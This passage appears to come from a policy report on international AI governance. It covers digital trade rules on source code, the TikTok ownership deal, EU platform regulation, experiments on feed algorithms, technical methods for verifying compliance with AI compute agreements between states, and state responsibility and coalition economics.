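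The same conference failed to renew a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions that had applied to all WTO members since 1998. The ban expired on 30 March, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a WTO meeting in October did not revive it.

The e-commerce agreement is still waiting for acceptances. In July the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning its status at the WTO, while Singapore and China defended it, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The agreement has since reached 67 participants. Switzerland, one of them, is consulting the public until 28 January 2027, according to a government notice reproduced in Ziegler's *WTO* (2026). Rules on source code could still return,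 because the parties may reopen unresolved issues from earlier drafts in future talks.

The second Trump administration has instead sought to protect code through bilateral deals. Its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia bars that country from requiring American companies to hand over source code as a condition for doing business there.

### The review of the North American agreement

The USMCA's clause remains in force, but its future is less certain than it was a year ago. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the agreement for another 16 years. The three countries must now review it every year (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*), and it will expire in 2036 unless they agree otherwise (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*).

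Talks were continuing in mid-November. *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, describing them as "two steps forward, one step back". ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, kept by an association of trade compliance staff, records no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on the digital chapter, but it lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible changes. Such a letter could settle, either way, whether weights are protected. If it protected them without widening the regulator's exception, the hypothetical Canadian inspection law would become much harder to defend.

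### Digital economy agreements

Other trade agreements promote cooperation on AI. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020. China applied to join in 2021, and South Korea joined in 2024. *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*, a scholarly article, calls DEPA the first stand-alone agreement of its kind and says that its founders explicitly aimed to shape global norms.

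The preamble to the *Text of the DEPA* (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry) recognises that the agreement must keep evolving with the digital economy. Under the agreement's article on AI, members agree to try to promote frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible use, based on principles such as transparency, fairness and explainability. DEPA has no source-code clause, so it does not restrict inspections.

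The duty on AI is weak because members only have to make an effort. They do not have to test models, and it would be hard to prove that a government had not tried. The practical benefit is that officials who compare their national frameworks may end up asking companies for similar documents, which would lower the cost of complying in several countries. Governments can also include both a source-code clause and an article on AI cooperation in one agreement, as Singapore and Australia did in 2020.

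CPTPP members may also add the exception for regulators that Article 14.17 lacks. They decided in November 2025 to negotiate an update to their e-commerce chapter, and AI is one of the subjects under discussion.

### TikTok's algorithm

Source-code clauses treat an algorithm as a company's property, but in the dispute over TikTok, the United States and China treated the app's recommendation algorithm as a matter of national security. TikTok belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance and owes much of its success to this algorithm, which chooses the videos each person sees.

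A recommendation system predicts how a user will react to each available video and ranks the videos by score. In 2021 *The New York Times* described an internal TikTok document with a simplified formula:

Score = chance of a like × value of a like + chance of a comment × value of a comment + expected viewing time × value of viewing time + chance of a play × value of a play

The company chooses how many points each type of engagement is worth. Suppose a like is worth 5 points and each second of viewing 0.05, and two videos are equally likely to play. The system predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and 20 seconds of viewing for the first video. For the second, it predicts 4%, 5% and 15 seconds. If a comment is worth 5 points, the first video scores higher, by 1.55 to 1.20. If the company raises the value of a comment to 20, the second scores higher, by 1.95 to 1.70. A small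 adjustment could change what millions of people see, perhaps in favour of videos that start arguments, without anyone removing a post. An inspector who read only the code might not notice a bias, because the predicted probabilities come from a trained model.

China acted first to control this system. In August 2020, after President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed a licence to transfer the algorithm to a foreign buyer, which gave Beijing a veto over any sale that included it. In October 2026, China proposed extending the same list to large models and agents.

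In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it by 19 January 2025. After a sale, ByteDance and the new company could have no "cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline. The Court relied on the risk that China could obtain data on 170 million American users, and did not decide whether the fear of covert manipulation would have justified the law on its own. Trump then delayed enforcement for a year while his officials negotiated with China.

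The deal closed on 22 January 2026. A new joint venture runs the American service, and its owners are:

- Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX, with 15% each
- ByteDance, with 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law treats a company as under foreign control
- other investors, including affiliates of existing ByteDance shareholders, with the remaining 35.1%

The joint venture promised to retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance kept control of advertising and online shopping. A senior Chinese internet regulator had said in September 2025 that the arrangement would include a licence for the algorithm, which allowed China to say it had not given the technology away.

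It is debatable whether this meets the American law. A licence is a continuing relationship, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had warned against one. But the law leaves the decision to the president, and Trump had already approved the plan. Retraining probably gives the new owners real control over the values in the formula and the predictions. They may still depend on ByteDance for improvements to the underlying design, as NATO depends on Palantir for updates to Maven.

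The sale also did not let outsiders see how the system works. Within days, some users complained that videos critical of the Trump administration were no longer reaching viewers. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. California's governor announced a review, but neither the governor nor the users could check the company's explanation from outside.

### Europe's platform rules and American trade threats

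The EU has tried to regulate recommendation systems regardless of who owns them. Its Digital Services Act applies the strictest duties to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations, offer a feed that doesn't depend on a profile of the user, and assess risks to elections and public debate. The European Commission can order a company to explain its algorithms and provide access to them, and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

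Romania's 2024 presidential election showed why governments want such powers. The constitutional court annulled the first round that December after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign promoting Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate who had come first. The European Commission opened an investigation the same month into whether TikTok had managed the risks from its recommendation system. In a separate case, the Commission preliminarily found in February 2026 that TikTok's design, including its highly personalised recommendations, was addictive and broke the law. TikTok rejected that finding. The American joint venture does not cover Europe, where ByteDance still runs the service.

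American objections turned the rules into a trade dispute. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations harmed American companies. In August the EU and the United States promised in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU insisted that its platform laws were not negotiable. Days later, Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries that kept such rules.

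On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, its first penalty under the Act. American officials called the fine an attack on free speech. Later that month the US trade representative named European companies that could face restrictions in return, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred five Europeans from entering the United States: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act, and four campaigners.

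The Commission fined X over its blue check marks, which it said misled users about who had been verified, and over the poor access X gave to advertising records and data for researchers. It did not fine X for leaving posts online. American critics have a better argument about the Act's duty to reduce risks. A company that is unsure how much a regulator expects may hide lawful posts to be safe, and it may apply the same policy in the United States.

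They also complain that the rules fall mainly on American firms. The Act's wording does not discriminate by nationality, because its threshold depends on the number of users and also covers TikTok, AliExpress and Temu from China and Zalando from Germany. But a neutral threshold can still burden one country's companies most, and trade law can treat that as discrimination. The EU would answer that American firms are affected most because they run most of the largest platforms. Source-code clauses would not help the United States much, because it has no agreement with the EU that contains one, and even the USMCA lets regulators demand an algorithm for a specific investigation.

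### How allies work against foreign manipulation

Governments that disagree about platform rules can still warn each other about foreign campaigns. The EU's diplomatic service uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" for coordinated and deceptive behaviour, such as running networks of fake accounts. The definition covers how people spread a message, whether or not the message is true, so allies can share lists of accounts and website addresses without agreeing on which opinions are acceptable.

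The G7 set up a Rapid Response Mechanism in 2018, which Canada coordinates, and the EU opened a Rapid Alert System among its members in 2019. The response to Doppelganger, a Russian disinformation operation, shows how such work can proceed. The operation copied the websites of publications such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* and filled the copies with false articles. The research group EU DisinfoLab exposed it in 2022, a French government agency published technical evidence in 2023, and the US Justice Department seized 32 of its web domains in 2024. Each step made the next easier, but the process took two years and the operators kept registering new addresses.

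The United States has since withdrawn from much of this cooperation. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office on foreign manipulation, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused of helping to censor Americans. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had also ended agreements with European governments on countering disinformation. The allies lost a partner with unusually good intelligence and the legal power to act against American web hosts. The EU announced a new centre in November 2025 to coordinate its members' defences, but it cannot replace that intelligence or legal power.

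### What experiments show about opinion

Experiments give a mixed picture of how much recommendation systems change what people think. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports a study conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. The study included more than 20,000 people on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

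Meta temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, as Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024. This weakens the study, because it compared the time-ordered feed with the changed version of the ranked feed rather than the normal one.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on some current issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. People who switched the other way did not move in the opposite direction. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. This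 could also help explain why the earlier Facebook study found no effect, since turning off an algorithm after years of use may not undo its effects.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank X feeds without the platform's help. They moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days before the 2024 election. Seeing fewer of these posts improved people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more worsened them by a similar amount. The shift is small for one person, but the researchers estimated that it matched about three years of change in these feelings across the American population.

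None of these experiments tested the danger that Congress had in mind, in which a foreign government secretly adjusts a feed for years. The closest evidence on TikTok is observational. For *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China* (2025), Finkelstein and colleagues opened new accounts and searched for terms such as "Tiananmen" and "Tibet". TikTok showed them less content critical of China than Instagram or YouTube did. Heavy TikTok users in their survey also viewed China's human rights record more favourably. But people who already liked China may have chosen to use TikTok more, and different users upload different videos to each platform, so these findings do not prove that anyone manipulated the algorithm. Since the change of ownership in January 2026, researchers can run a better test by repeating the searches and comparing the results.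 In Europe they can also request platform data under the Digital Services Act, a right they do not have under American federal law.

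## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

No AI safety agreement between states yet gives one government a way to check what another is doing. The Council of Europe treaty relies on each party's own reports, and the US–China channel on each side's willingness to send a warning. That may be enough for sharing research, but not for limiting how powerful a model each country may train, because a government that kept to the limit could fall behind a rival that secretly broke it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues report in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance, asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too.

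Interest in verification, or checking that other parties keep an agreement, grew in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### What a verifier has to establish

A verifier needs to know where large amounts of compute are, what their owners use them for, and whether the resulting models met agreed tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a cheater would target whichever of these checks is easiest to evade. For example, even perfect monitoring of known data centres would not reveal a training run in a secret one.

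Most proposals focus on advanced chips because they are physical objects that come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Data and algorithms are harder to monitor because they are easy to copy in secret.

### How many chips a large run needs

Suppose an agreement covers any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. China's draft export list uses this threshold, and so does a bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026). Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it does 400 trillion (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) useful operations a second, the calculation is:

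10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 30,000 H100s would need about 96 days. The chips would draw roughly 30 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

Newer chips can do the same training in less space and time. Nvidia's B200 would do about 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second at the same efficiency, so 30,000 of them could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 43 days. Better training methods also reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability. If they halved that number every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take an eighth as many in three years.

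| Training run | Operations | Chips needed to finish in 96 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 10<sup>26</sup> | 30,000 |
| B200, 16-bit numbers | 10<sup>26</sup> | 13,300 |
| B200, 8-bit numbers | 10<sup>26</sup> | 6,700 |
| B200, 16-bit numbers, after three years of better methods | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,700 |

Developers can also make a training run much harder to find by spreading it over several sites. Thirty buildings with 1,000 H100s in each would draw about one megawatt per building. If slower connections between them wasted a fifth of the compute, the run would take only 24 days longer, 120 instead of 96.

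A limit on training compute can miss compute used after the main training run. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the best ones. The Frontier Act counts this compute towards the 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but from outside it can look much like serving customers. A model can also perform better if it reasons for longer before answering, and a limit on training does not cover that compute.

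Negotiators would therefore have to choose a threshold that inspectors could enforce and lower it as methods improved. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found that four published proposals would ban training above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A 96-day run on H100 chips would need 300 of them to reach the lowest limit and 300,000 to reach the highest. The strictest proposal, from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Such a cluster would take about 18 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which the proposal would start to monitor training.

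### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and again whenever it is packaged, sold or installed. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of data centres and compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible for new chips because so few companies make them.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could carry out 33 of the 96-day runs at once. However, many of the missing chips probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide.

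Location checks could show whether a registered chip had moved. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A chip registered in Norway could not pass this test from China unless someone had extracted its key. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional location software for its customers.

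Satellites can find large sites without the other country's consent, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site can run about 10,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 290 days. Smaller sites look much like hospitals or hotels from above. They are also harder to pick out from electricity records, since there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a government concealed it.

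People may be the best source of information about hidden sites. A large secret project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom could talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes almost ready to use, but the success of these programmes would depend on how many people knew about the secret project and how loyal they were.

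### Checking what known chips do

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed one of the first detailed systems for checking training runs. The system uses hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

1. Each chip occasionally saves a hash of the model weights in its memory.
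2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask for the matching records.
4. They repeat parts of the training in a secure way to check that it produces the same weights.

A hash with no matching record would suggest an undeclared run. But many chips now in use lack the security features this system needs, and a government might not trust features that a foreign company built in. Researchers have therefore turned to devices outside the chip.

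**Network devices.** Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It sends the inspectors hashes of everything that enters or leaves, while the operator keeps the original data. Inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed facility for checking. The chance of catching a false record is:

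Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Here *p* is the share of records that are false and *k* is the number that inspectors check. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed stays the same however much traffic the data centre handles, so the method is practical for very large sites. The gateway would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training itself.

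**Power sensors.** Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current during permitted work. Software that had learned only the current patterns of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained AI training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Two earlier systems that learned from examples of training were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary tests but did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises.

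The trial used a very small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson also found two ways the system could fail without warning. In the first, the software had not learned one kind of permitted work. Inspectors could discover this by running known training and checking whether the alarm went off. In the second, the operator secretly ran training while inspectors were recording permitted work. The alarm could then miss disguised training even though it still went off for training run openly, so inspectors would need to be sure what the chip was doing during the recording.

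False alarms may be harder to manage. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 an hour. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, and inspectors could combine signals from many chips. Even so, a system for a whole data centre would need far fewer false alarms per chip.

**On-site inspections.** Inspectors would still need to check that nobody had bypassed the sensors or added a hidden cable. They could monitor the site with cameras between visits. If they could not establish what a group of chips was doing, an agreement could require the operator to switch the chips off, which is much easier to confirm.

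### Testing a model without revealing it

A government may want proof that a rival's model cannot help make a biological weapon, but the developer won't hand over the weights, and the government won't reveal its test questions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing the model in a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard together.

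The developer would first give the inspectors a hash of the model. It would then load the model into the sealed centre, where a computer would confirm that the hash matched. The inspectors would load their secret questions, and only an agreed result, such as a pass or fail, would leave the building.

The inspectors would also need to know that customers were using the approved model. They could take a random sample of recorded answers, run the same questions again on the approved version, and compare the results. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the British engineering company Amodo, describes a pilot of this kind on a rack of H200 chips. Small rounding differences can change a model's answers from one run to the next, so the software has to distinguish those changes from ones caused by using a different model.

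A poor test is unreliable even in a sealed centre, so negotiators would also have to resolve the problems with testing methods that the AI safety institutes ran into in their joint exercises.

### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They thought engineers might build and install devices outside the chip within several months, while new features inside chips would take several years to spread. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still found that several tools that international proposals depend on do not exist in a form reliable enough for governments.

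| Method | Status in late 2026 | Likely time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | In use | Ready for large sites that nobody is hiding |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | In use in other fields | Little preparation |
| Registry of new chips | Proposed | No firm estimate; depends on chipmakers and governments |
| Location checks | Early software; a 16-chip test under way | 18 months for the test |
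| Network devices | Parts on sale; pilots under way | Months to build, a few years for wide use |
| Power sensors | Trial on one chip | Months to build, a few years for wide use |
| Training records checked by chips | Proposed | Several years |
| Neutral test centre | Proposed | A few years |

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the plan for the start-up's 16-chip test at a European research institute. An independent team will try to defeat the verification system without showing the company its plans, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid Computing wants to estimate compute from power use to within 10% and detect unauthorised moves of chips. It acknowledges that the result will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to extend the system to 100,000 chips.

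American and Chinese researchers have begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) calls for research into methods that both countries could trust. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare such methods. Joint research would help because neither government is likely to accept equipment that only the other has examined.

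### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

Shavit notes that nuclear inspectors faced a similar dual-use problem. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures it, seals containers and installs cameras. Inspectors also know roughly how much material one bomb requires, which the agency puts at about eight kilograms for plutonium.

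The IAEA's early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret programme, which inspectors found only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take dust samples that may reveal undeclared work. An AI agreement that monitored only declared data centres could likewise miss undeclared ones.

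The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer model for an AI agreement in one respect, because its inspectors regularly enter private factories that make ordinary products. Companies may cover sensitive equipment, and inspectors can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty. A neutral AI test centre would likewise report only what is needed to check compliance. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. But Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013, and inspectors found serious gaps in its declaration. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has, perhaps because accusing a government is politically risky.

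AI lacks several features that helped these systems:

- Nuclear and chemical work can leave physical traces, whereas a deleted training run may leave none. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a related point, that experts have no agreed measurement that reveals a harmful model in advance.
- Eight kilograms of plutonium will still matter in ten years, but the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.
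- Inspectors can lock up plutonium, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

An AI agreement would be easier to check than a nuclear or chemical one in some ways. Very few countries can make advanced chips, while many have uranium or chemical factories. Hashes also allow an exact comparison between what a developer declared and what it later shows, whereas physical measurements always have some error.

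Political will may be the largest difference between verifying nuclear agreements and verifying AI agreements. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argued that governments would probably be less willing to accept costly and intrusive checks for AI because they considered it less urgent, though this could change as the risks grew. The talks between Trump and Xi suggest that AI has since become more urgent for both governments, but neither has offered to admit inspectors.

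### Secrecy, cost and cheating

Sceptics can argue that inspection equipment would be ideal for spying. A data centre may hold model weights worth billions of dollars, customers' private data and military plans. Cankaya and colleagues propose splitting the optical cable that runs to the inspectors, so that the operator receives a copy of every signal and can confirm that it contains only hashes. This is a good answer for commercial data centres but a less convincing one for military data centres, whose location or level of activity may itself be secret. A treaty that exempted military data centres would be easier to sign, but it would give states an obvious place to cheat.

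Governments could also misuse the equipment against their own citizens or companies. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting checks to very large amounts of compute and requiring several parties to approve any use of tools that can shut chips down. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could also guide evaders. Public tests carry that risk, but they let engineers fix weaknesses before a treaty depends on the equipment.

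Equipment costs look manageable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that devices on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the site (under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre), and devices on its internal network 0.2% to 1.5% ($20 million to $150 million). Nobody has installed this hardware at such a scale, and the estimates leave out guards, inspectors and the sealed facility. Delays to a developer's work could cost more than any of these.

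Cheating is the hardest objection to answer, because no combination of methods would catch every violation. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya argues that inspectors need only make cheating not worth the risk. A government will be deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than twice the gain. A penalty that large is plausible if a secret training run would bring a lead of a few months. It is much less plausible if leaders believe that the first country to build a superhuman system would gain lasting dominance, because then no penalty might be large enough.

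Deterrence also depends on how governments respond to an alarm. A mismatched hash could result from cheating, a software fault or a damaged chip. Cheats would have little to fear if governments excused every alarm as a fault, but the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every fault as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of steps that require the operator to disclose progressively more, until investigators can tell an error from a deliberate breach.

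## How states could share responsibility for AI safety

Before inspectors can check whether a state has kept a promise, governments have to decide what each state owes. This is hard with AI because several countries may contribute to one system. For example, a criminal might use an American company's agent, running in a Malaysian data centre on chips with South Korean memory, to shut down mobile payments in Kenya. Kenya could make respectable arguments under international law against some of the governments involved, but it would probably get little compensation.

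### The duty to prevent harm across borders

A state must take reasonable care to stop activities on its territory from causing serious harm in other states. The rule grew out of a dispute over fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in Canada, which damaged farms and forests in the US state of Washington. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) reached a similar result outside environmental law in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for not warning British warships about mines in the Corfu Channel.

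Lawyers call the required care "due diligence". In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ explained that this includes regulating private companies and that states with greater means must do more. Kenya would therefore have to show that the US government could foresee the danger from an American model and failed to take steps that a careful government would have taken, such as requiring tests before release. Damage abroad would not be enough on its own to put the United States in breach of the rule.

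It is less certain that the duty covers software. UN members agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, but described this as a voluntary norm.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's possible threat to human survival, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. Their argument combines the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible. If courts accepted this argument, a government could break the law by failing to regulate AI, even if AI had not yet caused any harm. But they acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is still disputed. A general duty to take precautions also would not specify which rules a government should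 pass.

### When several states contribute to one harm

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out rules on state responsibility, and courts treat much of the text as customary law. Under these rules, each state is responsible for its own conduct. A private company's acts count as the state's only in limited cases, such as when the state directed or controlled them. If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state can claim against any of them but can't recover more than it lost. A state that knowingly helps another break international law is also responsible for that help.

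Australia, Britain and New Zealand governed Nauru together while phosphate mining stripped much of the island's land. Nauru later used the rule about several wrongdoers to sue Australia alone, and in 1992 the ICJ allowed the case to proceed. Australia settled the next year for A$107 million, and the other two countries agreed to contribute.

Kenya's case would be harder because the governments would have made separate mistakes. The United States might have failed to require tests, and Malaysia might have ignored a warning about the data centre's customer. The Commission's rules give little guidance on how to divide one loss between states that failed in different ways. In 2020 scholars led by André Nollkaemper proposed that states should share responsibility whenever their separate wrongs contribute to an injury that cannot be divided, but their principles are not binding.

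A court might never hear the case, because the International Court of Justice can judge a state only with its consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts the court's jurisdiction in general. The rules are therefore more useful to negotiators, who can write clearer duties into an agreement before an accident happens.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators have the most experience of dividing duties in advance. The 1992 UN climate convention gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities": all must act, but rich countries must do more. The China-based World Internet Conference has a similar idea for AI. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose leaders include researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, would base each country's responsibility on its development and capacity.

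If governments assigned AI safety duties using the climate convention's list of developed countries, China would have lighter duties than Iceland. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for developed countries. The United States never ratified it, and China, which had no limit, became the largest emitter. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by basing duties on the compute a country hosts or the models its companies train, which would put China and the United States in the same class.

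The table applies the three legal ideas to four kinds of state. A country can belong to more than one of them.

| State's role | Duty to prevent harm | Responsibility for a shared wrong | Differentiated duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds frontier models, such as the US and China | Regulate developers, require tests and warn others of danger | Pay for losses caused by its own failure to regulate | The strictest rules, and money for testing elsewhere |
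| Hosts large data centres, such as Malaysia and the UAE | Act on signs that customers are doing harm | Pay if it ignored a danger it should have stopped | Checks on the largest customers, with technical help |
| Supplies chips or machines, such as South Korea and the Netherlands | Take care over sales with foreseeable dangers | Answer for knowingly helping another state break the law | Records of who buys the most powerful equipment |
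| Only uses AI, such as most small states | Pursue criminals on its own territory | Answer for its own misuse | Incident reports, in return for help and access |

An ordinary chip sale would almost never make the supplier responsible under existing law, because the supplier rarely knows of a particular wrong in advance. States that want suppliers to keep records would have to write that requirement into an agreement.

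### Why states stay outside agreements

Dividing duties fairly does not give states a reason to accept them. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied agreements that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In a simple version of his model, such agreements can have few members.

In a model with twenty identical states, each state can spend 3.5 on precautions that give every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. No state acts alone, because it would lose 2.5. If *k* states form a group and all take precautions, each member gains *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gains *k*.

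| Number of members | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 16.5 | No outsiders |

Only the group of four is stable. If one member left, precautions by the other three would cost each of them 3.5 and bring each only 3, so they would stop, and the state that left would lose its net gain of 0.5. A fifth state would not join, because it would gain a net 1.5 as a member instead of the 4 it gets outside. For the same reason, a member of a group of five would leave. All twenty states together gain 66 from the group of four, a fifth of the 330 they would gain if everyone took part.

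In the model, a large membership can also be a sign that an agreement achieves little. If precautions cost 18.5 instead of 3.5, a group of 19 would be stable, but even full participation would be worth only 1.5 to each state. Barrett found more generally that many states will stay in an agreement only when it improves little on what they would do without it. The long list of governments behind the New Delhi Declaration fits this pattern.

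### A benefit that outsiders cannot have

States could encourage others to join by giving members a trade benefit that outsiders don't get. Joining a group that already takes precautions costs a state 3.5 and brings it an extra 1, so it loses 2.5. A trade benefit above 2.5 therefore makes joining worthwhile. With a benefit of 3, the fifth member would get 5 − 3.5 + 3 = 4.5, compared with 4 if it stayed outside. The twentieth would get 19.5, compared with 19.

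William Nordhaus applied this idea to climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a climate club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a tariff on all goods from non-members. In his simulations, small tariffs could hold a large club together when the carbon price was moderate. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer already uses trade pressure by barring its members from trading the chemicals it controls with non-members. This pressure and cheap substitutes for the chemicals both helped persuade every UN member to join.

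Starting a club is harder than maintaining it, because a small club offers its members little extra trade. If each other member were worth 0.3 in extra trade, a state would join only when at least nine others were already members. A few large economies would have to join first. A general tariff on non-members would also conflict with the most-favoured-nation rule, and Nordhaus accepted that trade law would have to change.

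### When being first is the prize

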